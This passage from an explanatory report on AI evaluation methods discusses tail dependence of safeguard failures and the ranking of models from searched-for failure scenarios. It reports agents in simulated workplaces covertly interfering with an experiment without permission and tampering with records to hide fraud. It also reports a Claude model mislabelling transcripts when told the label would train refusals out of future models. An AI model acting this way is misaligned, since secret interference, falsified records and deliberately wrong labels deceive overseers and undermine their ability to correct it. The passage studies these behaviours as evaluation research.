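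Tail dependence measures this more directly. For two scores, it starts with the share of cases in the worst 1% on one that are also in the worst 1% on the other, then repeats this for the worst 0.1%, and so on. The tail-dependence coefficient is the value that this share approaches. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, a chapter for financial risk managers, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002) warn against assuming that what holds for normal distributions holds elsewhere. If two scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the coefficient is zero for any correlation below 1. The table shows how the overlap shrinks when the correlation is 0.8.

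| Share counted as extreme | Overlap with a correlation of 0.8 | Overlap if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 10% |
| 1% | 38% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 19% | 0.01% |

The overlap can be large in practice even though its limit is zero. If each safeguard misses 0.1% of prompts, two with these scores would both miss a prompt about 260 times as often as two independent ones. Other distributions with the same correlation can have much more overlap. For two measures that follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal, a correlation of 0.8 gives a coefficient of 49%.

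Correlation can also be close to zero when the extremes coincide. Suppose the same 1% of prompts are the worst for both safeguards, and the scores are otherwise unrelated. The Spearman correlation is then only 0.03, because the other 99% of prompts show no relationship. The same caution applies to the 0.973 correlation between WildChat and Petri scores.

*Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) surveys and compares several estimators of the coefficient. All of them need data from the tail, and a table of 20 models has only one model in its worst 5%. Tail data is easier to get from prompts than from models. With 100,000 prompts, an evaluator can list the 100 worst for each of two safeguards and count how many are on both lists.

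### When the evaluator goes looking for failures

Random queries seldom reveal rare failures, so evaluators often search for them deliberately. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Anthropic, 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used Petri to explore simulated workplaces where an AI agent might do harm. After finding a striking failure, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

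In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a planned experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it did so secretly. Another scenario has a company founder who wants to hide a payment to himself. There the researchers counted runs in which the agent altered company records to conceal evidence. The two scenarios put these six models in very different orders:

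| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Across the 12 models with results for both scenarios, the Spearman correlation is −0.14. Some of the reordering could reflect the different behaviours, since interfering means defying the user and tampering means obeying one. But neither column would rank the models fairly even on its own behaviour, because the researchers developed the experiment scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did much of the work on the fraud scenario against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that they didn't find the version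 of the setup that would make it fail.

Suppose two models each misbehave every time in ten of 1,000 possible scenarios, and the two sets of ten don't overlap. An evaluator tries scenarios on the first model until it fails, then runs the failing scenario 20 times on each model. The first model fails all 20 runs and the second fails none, although the models are equally safe across the 1,000 scenarios.

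The published Wilson intervals, such as 15% to 52% for 6 failures in 20 runs, account only for random variation between runs of the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models by how often it occurs. More runs would narrow the intervals, but the scenario would still be tailored to the models used in the search.

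Comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons across models. In another experiment, Claude models labelled transcripts in which an AI agent had refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt attached the penalty to the other label, the error rate was 3.3%. The 18 transcripts stayed the same, so the stated consequence probably caused the difference. Other companies' models mostly gave the correct label, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that those models are more reliable judges in general.

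To compare models more fairly, an evaluator could search against each one with the same budget and then run every model on all the scenarios found. The rates would still depend on the search method, and they wouldn't show how often those scenarios arise in use.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for extreme replies that also estimates their probability. The researchers draw prompts from a defined random distribution and measure how extreme each reply is, for example by its length. They keep the prompts with the most extreme replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, two rounds reach the most extreme 1% of prompts. If 30 of 100 prompts in that group produce replies that exceed the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is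 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models would produce excessively long replies, and they also measured repetitive replies for ten of those models. The method needs only the models' replies, so it works on commercial systems. Its probabilities apply to artificial prompts built from another model's representation of words, and changing that model can change the results considerably. The researchers therefore offer the figures for comparing models on a common set of prompts and caution against reading them as failure rates in actual use.
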